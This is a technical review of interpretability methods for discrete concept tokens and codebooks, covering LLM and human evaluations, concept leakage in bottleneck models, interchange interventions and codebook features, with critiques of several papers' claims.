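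Next, they asked four language models to rate how well a code explained a prediction. For each text, the models received the predicted label and the words or sentences that went with the code of the text's most influential word. The new method got an average rating of 1.89, compared with 1.82 for a version that used a single layer, 1.80 for a sparse autoencoder and 1.68 for clustering. An empty explanation automatically got 1. These differences are small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of almost 0.9. The models' ratings agreed strongly for toxic comments but hardly at all for news stories.

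The human study gives the best evidence. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 film reviews, but not the reviews themselves, and guessed whether the model had called each review positive or negative. The model had got about half of the reviews wrong, so people couldn't succeed just by guessing each review's true sentiment.

| | Codes | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model | 78.2% | 54.1% |
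| Agreement between people (1 is perfect) | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Average confidence out of 10 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

The people agreed with each other more than with the model, which suggests that about 15 of the 19 word clouds led nearly everyone to the right answer and about four led nearly everyone to the wrong one. If each cloud had been equally likely to be right or wrong, there would have been about a 1% chance of 15 or more being right, so the codes probably did convey the model's verdict. But the misleading clouds fooled people despite their high confidence. "Positive" and "negative" are also very coarse names, and the study doesn't test whether anyone could say what distinguishes one positive code from another.

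*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* gives more specific examples from a model that sorts news stories. One code covers baseball players such as Jeter and Ramirez, another football clubs such as Everton and Arsenal, and a third words about cancer drugs and vaccines. These codes look easy to name, but the researchers removed punctuation and common words from the codes' word lists before anyone judged them.

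Three language models also ranked the paper's codes against two clustering methods, in 600 cases from 12 combinations of model and task. The codes had the best average rank in 8 of the 12. One of those wins was the news task with the model Qwen, where the three averages were 2.00, 2.05 and 2.07. Without ties, random ranking would give every method an average of 2. The codes' clearest loss was in the same task with LLaMA, where they averaged 2.08 and the simpler clustering method averaged 1.19. A candidate can also rank first when none of the candidates makes sense. The judges saw both the true and the predicted label, so they were looking for a fit with a known answer. A person reading tokens to find out what the model will do doesn't have that help.

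### What meaningless codes would score

One way to check how much these scores mean is to shuffle the codes, so that each word occurrence gets a random one, and rerun the tests. Some of the results are easy to estimate. The table uses Garg and colleagues' figures for film reviews, and its first three rows are for RoBERTa.

| Test | Reported score | Estimate for shuffled codes |
|---|---|---|
| Label purity | 0.69 | Just over 0.50 |
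| How much a word's codes differ between positive and negative reviews (0 to 1) | 0.85 | Above 0.90 |
| Codes shared by reviews with the same label, compared with reviews with different labels | 4.3 times as many | About equal |
| People guess the model's verdict | 78% | About 50% |

The purity estimate assumes that each code has hundreds of words. Small codes score higher by chance, because the most common label in a small random sample usually covers more than half of the words. A code with ten random words would have an average purity of 0.62, and one with four would average 0.69.

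In the second row, shuffled codes would do better than the real ones. If a word occurs ten times in positive reviews and ten times in negative ones, and each occurrence gets one of several hundred codes at random, the two sets of codes will hardly overlap. So a high score in this row is not by itself evidence that the codes carry meaning. The comparison of shared codes is much more convincing, because it uses pairs of reviews with similar vocabulary and shuffling should remove the difference entirely.

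Shuffling is still an easy test to pass. A code that only collects occurrences of the word "boring" would have high label purity, since "boring" appears mostly in negative reviews, and people could infer the likely verdict from its word cloud. But the code would reveal nothing about the model except that the model had received the word.

A language model with random weights is a better control for this. It has learned nothing, but its internal state still depends on the input word, so codes fitted to it could produce neat lists of identical or related words. Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025, using sparse autoencoders instead of codebooks. They scored interpretability automatically, with one language model explaining each feature and another checking the explanation, and found that features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones.

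That result shows that a high score on such a test can come from patterns in the text rather than from anything the model learned, though it doesn't show that features in trained models are meaningless. Codebooks might do better or worse, but a judge's preference for coherent word lists could also come from patterns in the text. The case of "entertainment" is harder to explain this way, because the word stays the same while the code changes with the tone of the review. Even so, the natural next step is to count how often this happens in a random model with the same codebook method.

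### Codes that agents invent

Researchers who study communication between artificial agents encountered the problem of unjustified names years earlier. In a typical experiment, one network sees a picture and sends a message made of discrete symbols, and another uses the message to pick the right picture from several. The two train together and often become very accurate, which can lead researchers to treat the symbols as words without enough evidence.

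Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni showed in 2018 that agents can agree on a code that isn't about anything a person would name. They examined pairs of agents that had learned to communicate about photographs of ordinary objects. The two agents' internal representations matched each other almost perfectly, but did not capture what kinds of objects the pictures showed. The agents could even communicate about pictures of random noise.

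In *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) found a way to get codes that do match people's concepts. They first train the agents to build a codebook from groups of pictures that share a single concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. The agents then use that codebook to describe pictures with several concepts. To score the codes, the researchers pair each one with a single human concept, choosing the pairing that gives the most matches.

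| | Accuracy in the game | Match with human concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes, without the first step | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Coloured shapes, with the first step | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| QR codes, without the first step | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| QR codes, with the first step | 0.95 | 0.17 |

In the experiment with coloured shapes, each of the 17 concepts got exactly one code. These codes deserve their names, but the training already relied on people's concepts. The researchers chose which pictures belonged together, gave the codebook as many entries as there were concepts and set the length of each message to the number of concepts it had to convey. In a similar experiment with simple synthetic objects, using single pictures instead of groups reduced the match between codes and concepts almost to chance. The results on photographs were also weaker.

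With the QR codes, the agents again succeeded using symbols that mostly didn't correspond to the named values, identifying the right picture 98 percent of the time. Each code encodes five of these values, but a small change in them alters the whole pattern, so the picture has no separate part for each value. The same symbols scored 0.94 out of 1 on another common measure, how much information whole messages and whole descriptions share.

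## Information that a token carries beyond its name

Even a correctly named token can leak information that its name doesn't cover. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with dSprites, a set of pictures of single white shapes on black backgrounds. Suppose a network learns concepts for shape and size from fully labelled pictures and is then left unchanged. A second predictor receives only those concepts and must predict whether the shape is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. Shape and size are unrelated to the corner, so the predictor should do no better than chance. If it does better, the concepts also contain information about position.

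In the experiment behind this example, the shape was in the centre of every training picture. The network therefore never learned to keep position out of the other two concepts, and it failed to do so when the shapes moved towards the corners.

### Leakage as a gain in prediction

Call the tokens *M*, the label *Y* and the factor that the tokens should not encode *G*. In the example, *Y* is the nearer corner and *G* is position. Marconato and colleagues define leakage as the difference between two predictors' best possible scores:

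Λ = max E[log *q*(*Y* | *M*)] − max E[log *r*(*Y*)]

Here *q* is a predictor that uses the tokens and *r* is one that ignores them. Each score is the average logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the right answer. With two equally common corners, *r* can only give each a probability of one half, which scores −1 bit. If the tokens allow *q* to give one corner a probability of 80 percent and be right 80 percent of the time, it scores −0.72 bits, so the leakage is 0.28 bits.

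The definition also requires the experimenter to set the position independently of everything else. If large shapes appeared mostly in the top-right corner, a token that carried only size would still predict the corner, and that shouldn't count as leakage.

Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage lies between two amounts of mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

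*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ Λ ≤ *I*(*G*; *Y*)

The upper bound means the tokens can't carry more information about the corner than the position does. The lower bound allows for networks whose representations are partly random. When a given picture always gets the same tokens, Λ equals *I*(*M*; *Y*).

Marconato and colleagues then mistakenly reverse the data-processing inequality and conclude that if leakage is zero, the tokens contain no information about position. Under this inequality, processing a signal can't add information about its source. The tokens and the label both depend on position and have no other connection once the experimenter sets position independently, so the tokens can carry information about the label only by carrying information about position. The correct result is therefore *I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *G*). The journal version repeats the mistake.

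A small example shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the shape appears equally often in each quarter of the picture, and the tokens reveal only whether it is in the upper or lower half. The tokens then contain one bit about position. If the label is "left or right", they don't help predict it and leakage is zero, whereas leakage is one bit if the label is "upper or lower".

The paper separately proves the converse, that tokens with no information about position can't leak for any label that depends only on position. So a test with one label can show that tokens leak, but can't show that they carry no unwanted information. A better test uses each unwanted factor of concern as the label in turn.

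### Two codes for purple

The definition is easy to apply to duplicate codes, which are harmless as a naming problem but may still leak. Suppose codes 23 and 58 both appear only with purple objects, and half of the purple objects are large. The network uses code 23 for 90 percent of the large ones and code 58 for 90 percent of the small ones:

| Share of all purple objects | Code 23 | Code 58 |
|---|---|---|
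| Large | 45% | 5% |
| Small | 5% | 45% |

Without the code, the size of a purple object is uncertain by one bit. With the code, one can guess the size correctly 90 percent of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The choice between the two codes therefore carries about 0.53 bits (1 − 0.47) of information on size, although both names are correct. The amount depends heavily on how uneven the choice is, and would be only 0.03 bits with 60 percent instead of 90.

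Merging the codes removes this information only if the network itself replaces both vectors with one. If a person just labels both codes "purple", the later layers still receive two different vectors, so the information still reaches them even though the labels don't show it.

Averaging over all objects can make such a leak look negligible. If purple is one of eight equally common colours and the other seven have one code each, the colour block as a whole carries only 0.53 / 8 ≈ 0.07 bits about size, even though a purple object's code predicts its size correctly nine times in ten.

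Small samples have the opposite effect, because chance patterns look like information. If a block used all 64 of its codes regularly and they had nothing to do with colour, a sample of 1,000 objects in eight colours would still give an estimate of about 0.3 bits of shared information. Shuffling the colours among the objects and recalculating shows how much of an estimate is due to chance.

### Do discrete codes prevent leakage?

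Much of the early work on concept bottleneck models traced leakage to continuous values. These models usually pass on *soft* concepts, such as a probability of 0.93 that an animal has fur, whereas a *hard* concept is either yes or no. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), give the example of a network that has to tell cats from dogs by fur and tail. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the concepts should be useless. But the network could give fur a slightly higher probability than tail whenever it recognises a cat, and do the reverse for dogs. The next layer could then tell the animals apart by comparing the two numbers.

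A network's concept probabilities can carry extra information even when the network wasn't trained to include it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", which were false for every remaining picture. After that training was finished, they trained a second network to tell from the two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69 percent of the time, while the true concept labels would have allowed only 50 percent.

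The probabilities were informative because they depend on how far a picture is from the network's boundary between "four" and "not four". A digit that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher probability than one that doesn't. The output for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the pictures varied most, and that position alone was enough to tell odd from even 86 percent of the time.

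Rounding the probabilities to yes or no would remove nearly all of this leakage. Havasi and colleagues say that such hard concepts avoid leakage, and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) likewise describes leakage as occurring with soft labels. Marconato and colleagues disagree about the cause. On their account, the fur value leaks because it depends on something other than fur, and a continuous value that depended only on fur would not leak. The two purples support this view, since those codes are discrete and still leak half a bit.

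A yes-or-no concept has no synonyms, but the network's errors in detecting it can still reveal extra information. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no concepts that are true of every cat and every dog. It always detects them in dogs but misses each one in 10 percent of cats, independently of the others. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, each concept is 95 percent accurate and carries only about 0.05 bits about the species. But 88 percent of cats have at least one concept missing, so the rule "anything missing means cat" classifies 94 percent of the animals correctly. Someone who checked the concepts one at a time would probably approve all of them.

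The main experimental evidence on hard concepts comes from Mahinpei and colleagues, who used concepts with no meaning. They drew random planes through the space of possible pictures and labelled each picture by which side of each plane it was on. A second network then had to tell zeros and sixes from ones and sevens.

| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
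| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

One hard concept was almost useless, but a hundred together were fairly informative, probably because they measure how much ink a picture contains. All the random weights were positive, so each concept roughly indicates whether the amount of ink is below a certain threshold. Many concepts with different thresholds measure that amount fairly precisely, which helps distinguish digits because zeros and sixes usually contain more ink than ones and sevens.

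Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite this work as showing that hard concepts leak too, though less than soft ones. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also holds that hard concepts can leak, through concepts that are irrelevant to the task. The experiment is weaker evidence than these descriptions suggest. If each answer correctly reports the side of its plane, it contains no information beyond its name, though that name is very unhelpful. The experiment shows that many correct answers together can reveal something that nobody would expect from any one of them, which may be just as misleading for a person reading a row of tokens.

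#### What hard concepts do protect against

Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard concepts on two tasks: predicting a hospital patient's early-warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever", and identifying 200 species of bird from 112 concepts. In joint training, a weight sets how much the concepts matter relative to the final answer. The concept columns give the share of cases in which every concept was right.

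| | Patients: concepts | Patients: answer | Birds: concepts | Birds: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, concept weight 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, concept weight 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, concept weight 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, predicted in sequence | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third row is the clearest sign of leakage. A list of concepts counts as wrong if even one of the 112 is wrong, so most individual concepts may still have been correct. Even so, the share of fully correct lists fell from nearly half to one in a thousand, while the network still got the species right 82 percent of the time, almost as often as before.

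The advantage of hard concepts over soft ones is less clear. On the bird data, the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft models for 60, which may explain part of the gap in concept accuracy. On the patient data, every model in the table trained for 20 passes, and the hard model's concepts were exactly as accurate as those of the soft model with weight 1.

The hard models were also protected by how they were trained, which has little to do with being hard. Their second part trained on the true concept labels and never on the first part's predictions, so it couldn't learn what the first part's mistakes meant. In the example with 20 concepts, the tokens would still contain the information about cats, but the next layer wouldn't have learned to use it.

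Token systems that learn without labels can't use this arrangement. In Wu and colleagues' model, the decoder trains together with the codes, so it can learn to use any regularity in how the network selects codes.

### Why networks leak

When its list of concepts is incomplete, a network can gain accuracy by leaking extra information through them. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two are true, and gave the network only two of them. When those two agree, they determine the answer. When they disagree, the answer depends on the missing third. Knowing both perfectly therefore gives 75 percent accuracy, which is what a network trained on their true labels achieved. The paper puts the ceiling at about 83 percent, which is too high. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts achieved over 90 percent.

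It did so by encoding the missing third concept in the two named ones. Each of those two predicted the missing concept with an *AUC* of about 0.75. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Leakage persisted when Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled unit for the missing concept. The unit didn't consistently learn that concept, and the two named units still predicted it with AUCs of nearly 0.7. Even when all three concepts had labels, each unit predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65. Removing the correlations between concepts wasn't enough to prevent leakage either, because two variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

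Havasi and colleagues identify another cause of leakage, which can operate even when the list of concepts is complete. Most bottleneck models predict each concept separately, so they can't represent the fact that an animal with fur won't have scales. If a picture is unclear, such a model may give both a moderate probability. A later layer can learn what this pattern means if it receives the probabilities, but not if it receives hard values. Predicting the concepts in sequence, so that the prediction for scales takes fur into account, removes this cause of leakage. The last row of the table above comes from a model that does this.

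The network's design matters too. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' toy problems, true concept labels gave 74.5 percent accuracy and soft predictions of the same concepts gave 95.9 percent. Changing only the function that produces the concept values lowered the second figure to 89.5 percent. So a bottleneck model's accuracy is not a measure of how relevant its concepts are to the task.

### Scores for leakage

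By 2025, researchers were distinguishing leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) defines both in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Here, *C*ᵢ is the true value of concept *i*, and *Ĉ*ᵢ is the network's representation of it.

- Concepts-task leakage occurs when *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*), so that the representation reveals more about the answer than the true concept does.
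- Interconcept leakage occurs when *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ), so that the representation reveals more about another concept than the true concept does.

The right-hand sides are needed because real concepts are often related. Birds with black wings often have black tails, and a wing token that reflects this isn't leaking. In the two purples example, colour and size are unrelated, so all 0.53 bits count as interconcept leakage.

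These comparisons can miss a leak. By the rules of mutual information,

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) − *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*) = *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y* | *C*ᵢ) − *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y* | *Ĉ*ᵢ).

The first term on the right is the information the representation adds to the true concept, and the second is the information it loses through errors. An inaccurate token may lose as much as it adds, making the difference zero. These comparisons also take one representation at a time, so they can miss information available only from several together.

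Makonnen and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the added information directly, for all concepts at once. Their score, *I*(*Y*; *Ĉ* | *C*), is the information that the representations add about the answer when every true concept is already known. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on the true concepts plus the network's representations. The estimate is the first classifier's average error (negative log-likelihood) minus the second's.

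They tested the score on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 features. Some determined the true concepts, and the others affected the answer and leaked into the "predicted" concepts. The score should fall as more features determine the true concepts, because fewer are left to leak. It did in nearly every setting, though how steadily depended on the classifier. Boosted decision trees worked best. Random forests often gave negative scores, which must be estimation errors because a true amount of information can't be negative.

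Leakage was generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, perhaps because each concept in a smaller set has to carry more information. In a preliminary test with real bottleneck models on artificial data, leakage fell as the weight on the concepts rose, which agrees with the results on birds and patients.

These tests show that the score can rank models by leakage, but not that a particular value, such as 0.2 bits, is accurate, because Makonnen and colleagues checked only the trend of the estimates and not their size. Like Λ, the score also depends on the chosen answer *Y*, so it can be zero for one task while the same tokens leak for another. For concept tokens, the natural remedy is to replace *Y* with size, position or lighting in turn.

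### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 conference paper argues against trying to remove all leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Nobody can annotate everything, or know in advance which concepts a future task will need. The picture *X* therefore still carries information about the answer once all the named concepts are known. In the notation above, *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is greater than zero. A model without leakage has to discard this information. User studies suggest that people aren't willing to give up much accuracy for interpretability, so such a model would go unused. The paper concludes that useful models must let some unnamed information through, and that the aim should be to control it.

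The paper calls leakage *benign* if the representation of each concept splits into two parts, one that changes when a person corrects the concept (*C̄*ᵢ) and a remainder (*R*ᵢ), and if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The remainders together contain everything relevant that the named concepts lack.
- Localisation: *I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ), where −*i* means all the concepts except *i*. The correctable part adds as much as the true concept would.

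Localisation rules out some trivial solutions, such as a remainder that contains the name of the species. That remainder would satisfy sufficiency, but correcting the wing colour would then add nothing.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for any error that remains in the network's answer after all the named concepts are set to their true values. The paper proves that this leads to sufficiency if localisation already holds. It hypothesises that localisation itself arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected values where they are is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere.

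#### The experiments

The main test uses the bird data with only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compares a model with minimal leakage to a *hybrid* trained with the penalty, which has the same 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled units.

| | Minimal leakage | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUC for the 22 concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

Correcting the hybrid's concepts also improved its answers, and after several corrections it did better than the other model did with all its concepts corrected. Without the penalty, large hybrids and some other leaky models hardly benefited from corrections. With the complete list of 112 concepts, even these models responded to corrections, though less than the model with minimal leakage. The harm therefore seems to come from leakage combined with missing concepts and unsuitable training, not from leakage alone.

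Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five. Two versions of the minimal-leakage model that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the penalty shared 2.01 with the minimal-leakage model.

The general pattern held on four more sets of concepts for models whose unnamed information survives a correction. On the least complete set, which included 9 of 85 animal attributes, models whose corrections overwrite the leaked information became less accurate as people corrected them. On a set of 717 kinds of scene with about 20 pictures each, the hybrids also needed a safeguard to stop the unlabelled units from memorising the training pictures.

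#### What kind of interpretability this covers

The paper fairly points out that critics of leakage often don't define interpretability. It uses three common proxies for it: whether the named concepts are accurate, whether corrections help, and whether the model gives weight to the same concepts as a model with little leakage. The well-trained hybrid does as well or better on these, and the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections is false.

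None of the three evaluates whether a person can predict the model's answer from the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a reader can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that the same is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. This reply confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's answer. Twenty-two concepts are too few to fully explain why a bird is a certain species, but if they are the only input to the model's final step, they fully determine its answer, even when it is wrong. A reader could therefore, in principle, work out the less accurate model's answer from the concepts, but not the hybrid's.

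The paper's figures imply that the hybrid is right and the other model wrong on at least 26 percent of the pictures. The most likely explanation is the 500 unlabelled units, so much of what the hybrid uses may be hidden from the reader. The comparison of weights isn't evidence against this, because it covers only the top five. Many small weights can together have more effect than a few large ones, and a small weight can matter a great deal if its unit has large values.

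The hybrid is also an unusual example of leakage, because it carries extra information alongside the named concepts, not necessarily within them. Havasi and colleagues recommend a very similar design, which they call a side-channel, as a way to *avoid* leakage. Their version adds as many as 100 unnamed yes-or-no units. On both of their tasks, it recovered the accuracy that hard concepts lost when the concept list was incomplete.

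They also score how complete the named concepts are with *I*(*Y*; *C*) / *I*(*Y*; *C*, *X*), which is 1 when the picture adds no information about *Y* beyond those concepts. Users who need an answer based on the named concepts alone can average out the side-channel and accept the loss in accuracy. They can't do this with the two purples, because the extra information and the colour share a code.

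The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The argument from incompleteness is good, especially for tokens that have to rebuild a whole picture. Wu and colleagues' decoder needs information about the lighting and the exact angle of a cube, and if no block is free for that information, it will probably end up in the blocks for colour and shape. This is a reason to give unnamed information its own blocks, where a reader can at least see that something is missing from the description, rather than to accept a colour token that also indicates size.

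## Whether the network uses its tokens as their names suggest

A correct name describes when a token appears, but not how the rest of the network uses it. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the computation that produced the output, and an explanation based on correctly named tokens can still be unfaithful. Suppose a network that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe has one token for colour and one for shape, both correctly named. Someone who reads "red, round" followed by "ripe" will probably conclude that the network based its output on colour. But the later layers may ignore the colour token and classify every round fruit as ripe.

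An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. A complete list of the network's multiplications and additions describes its computation exactly, but reading it wouldn't help anyone predict what the network will do.

### Swapping one token

The standard test is to change one token and see what happens to the output. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, developed a precise version for language models, to test whether part of a model's internal state holds one attribute of something, such as the continent of a city:

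1. Give the model the text "Tokyo is a large city" and record the part that supposedly holds the continent.
2. Give it "Paris is in the continent of", but overwrite the same part with the recorded value. The model should now answer "Asia".
3. Do the same with "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

This is an *interchange intervention*. The new value comes from a real input because most possible values never occur in practice, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.

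The results give two scores, one for effect and one for isolation. For an attribute *A*:

- Effect is the share of swaps after which the answer about *A* matches the source (Tokyo).
- Isolation is the share of answers about another attribute that stay correct for the original (Paris), averaged over all the other attributes.

The same scores work for concept tokens. In these invented results, a network answers questions about an object's colour, shape and size after someone replaces the object's colour token with one from another object. Bold marks the wrong answers.

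| Object | Source of the colour token | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red cube | Small blue sphere | Blue | Cube | **Small** |
| Small green sphere | Large red cube | Red | Sphere | Small |
| Large blue cylinder | Small green sphere | Green | Cylinder | **Small** |
| Small purple cube | Large gray cylinder | Gray | Cube | **Large** |
| Large gray sphere | Small purple cube | **Gray** | Sphere | Large |

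The colour changed as it should in four of five swaps, so the effect score is 0.8. The shape stayed the same in all five and the size in only two, so isolation is (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7. The colour token evidently also carries information about size, and the later layers use it, which a probe alone could not have shown. The test can detect this only because the two objects in each row differ in size. If both had been large, the size answer would have been right whether or not the colour token carried size information.

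Huang and colleagues average the two scores, which gives 0.75 here. Very different results can have the same average. Swapping a token that the network ignores gives an effect of 0 and an isolation of 1, while swapping all of an object's tokens at once gives an effect of 1 and an isolation of 0, so both average 0.5. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses this test, includes the second case as a baseline. It finds that swapping the model's full vector fails to separate a city's country from its other attributes.

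The failed swap in the last row is harder to interpret. The network may not use the token at all, or a second token may also encode gray and outweigh the swapped one. When several tokens encode the same property, it makes sense to swap them together as well as one at a time.

Tokens built into the network have a practical advantage in this test. To swap a feature from a sparse autoencoder, researchers have to translate the network's state into features and back. Huang and colleagues point out that this is exact only if the autoencoder reconstructs the state perfectly, and that the method becomes less faithful as the reconstruction error grows. With a built-in codebook, researchers can replace one entry directly with another.

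### Why redrawn pictures aren't enough

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test when they changed single codes and had the decoder redraw a CLEVR-Easy scene. The colour block would do well on both scores, except for the cylinder that vanished. If block 3 were named "position", its isolation score would be lower, because the object's size changed when it moved.

Closer objects look bigger, so the change in size may not be an error in the network. One could check by moving the real object in the rendering software and comparing the change in its apparent size with the change the decoder produces. If the two match, block 3 works as its name suggests.

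Wu and colleagues also took the replacement codes from the codebook, not from other pictures, so some may never have occurred with the object's remaining codes. This could be why the cylinder disappeared.

Even a perfect score on this test would apply only to the decoder. A classifier that receives the same tokens is a separate network with its own weights. Suppose codes 12 and 40 both make the decoder paint an object blue. If code 12 appeared mostly with large objects when the classifier was trained, the classifier may treat it as evidence that an object is large. Replacing code 12 with code 40 would leave the picture unchanged but could change the classifier's answer.

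In *Neural Concept Binder*, the decoder reconstructs an object from its continuous blocks, while the classifier receives only a row of zeros and ones marking which codes are present. The reconstructed picture is useful for naming a code, but finding out how the classifier uses that code requires changing the classifier's input and seeing how its output changes.

### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) ran such swaps on networks that compute with their codes. They started with a trained transformer and inserted codebooks into every layer, after each attention head, each feedforward block, or both. Each codebook compares the vector it receives with all its codes and passes on the unweighted sum of the *k* most similar ones. The researchers then trained the whole network further on its original task, with an extra penalty for codes that were far from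 the vectors they replaced.

The main test used an artificial machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state led to ten others, which were picked at random beforehand, and the machine was equally likely to move to any of the ten. The network received the states as a stream of digits, with nothing to indicate that pairs of digits formed states, and had to predict the next digit.

With one active code per codebook, the network developed *state codes*, which appear on the second digit of a particular state. It also developed codes for a particular state followed by a particular digit. There are 686 such combinations, but each feedforward layer had only 128 neurons, so no layer could have had a separate neuron for each one.

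When a state code appeared, the machine was in the named state 97.1 percent of the time on average. For comparison, Tamkin and colleagues searched for the neuron that best detected each state while finding the same share of that state's occurrences as the code did. These neurons were correct 70.5 percent of the time. The codes scored high partly because the researchers selected them for appearing reliably on one state, but the neurons were also selected and still did much worse.

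#### The effect of swapping codes

The 97.1 percent score concerns only the names. To test the codes' role in the computation, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the codes for one state with the codes for another and let the network finish. They measured how far its next-digit predictions were from those it normally makes in the new state, averaged over 500 random transitions.

Replacing the state codes in the feedforward layers moved the predictions most of the way to the new state. With the codes for a state plus a digit, the predictions became almost identical to those for the new state. This is strong evidence that the network uses these codes as their names suggest.

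However, the network uses the codes as a group. Changing the code in one feedforward layer, or all the codes in the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. A reader who found one code for state 40 would have named it correctly, but would be wrong to expect that changing that code alone would make the network behave as if it were in a different state.

The experiment tests whether changing the codes has the intended effect, not whether it leaves the rest of the prediction unchanged. That is reasonable for this machine, because its next move depends only on its current state, so nothing else about the prediction ought to stay the same. In ordinary text, some other things should stay the same when the topic changes. Tamkin and colleagues also found topic codes in a language model with 410 million parameters and activated them while it wrote. The share of texts that mentioned football rose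 from 7.5 to 47.5 percent when they replaced one of the eight active codes in each relevant codebook, and to 95 percent when they replaced all eight. These figures don't show what else changed in the texts, and replacing all eight codes presumably removed a good deal of other information.

Some codes also appear in unexpected places. In a model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting appeared on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby words and retrieves it later. The name "fighting" may well be right, but someone reading the codes word by word would look for it on "quarrel" and not find it.

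#### The cost in accuracy

The network with the readable state codes was much worse at its task than the original. This table shows how often each version's generated sequences followed the machine's rules when moving from one state to the next.

| Location of codebooks | Active codes per codebook | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention only | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention and feedforward (the version analysed) | 1 | 63.7% |
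| Attention and feedforward | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention and feedforward | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention and feedforward | 128 | 95.8% |

The analysed network made invalid moves more than a third of the time. Random moves would be valid only 10 percent of the time, so the network had still learned a lot about the machine. Its accuracy at predicting the next digit fell only from 46.4 to 45.3 percent, a small drop that doesn't reflect how often it broke the rules.

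The versions that nearly matched the original lose much of what made the codes attractive. One keeps continuous values in the feedforward layers, where the swaps had the most effect. The other adds up 128 codes at a time in each codebook, too many for most people to follow. Even with codebooks only on its attention heads, the language model also lost accuracy, predicting the next word or part of a word correctly 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.5 percent without them. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters did as well as the version with codebooks.

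The swaps therefore support a faithful description of the modified network, but they don't show how the original reached 96.8 percent. The original may have used a different method, since further training changed its weights as well as adding the codes.

### A classifier that reads tokens

*Neural Concept Binder* tests whether tokens can explain the decisions of a separate neural classifier. The classifier sorts pictures of single objects into three classes using only their codes. The researchers found the most important codes for each class, named those codes by inspecting examples, and summarised the result in a phrase.

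| True rule | Names of the important codes | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Large, gray cube | Large; gray (three codes); red or gray | "A large gray object" |
| Small, metal cube | Cube; small (four codes) | "A small cube" |
| Large, blue sphere | Sphere; blue (two codes); small or blue; blue, green or purple | "A blue sphere" |

Every summary leaves out one of the three properties in the rule. This is plausible because the classifier only has to tell these three classes apart. If the only large gray objects in the training pictures are cubes, it doesn't need to check the shape. The first summary is therefore useful because it suggests a possible shortcut, in which the classifier might put a large gray sphere in the first class.

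It remains only a possibility because of how the researchers selected the codes. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. For each class, they discarded negative contributions, summed the rest over all the pictures, rescaled the totals within each block and kept the codes that scored above 0.25.

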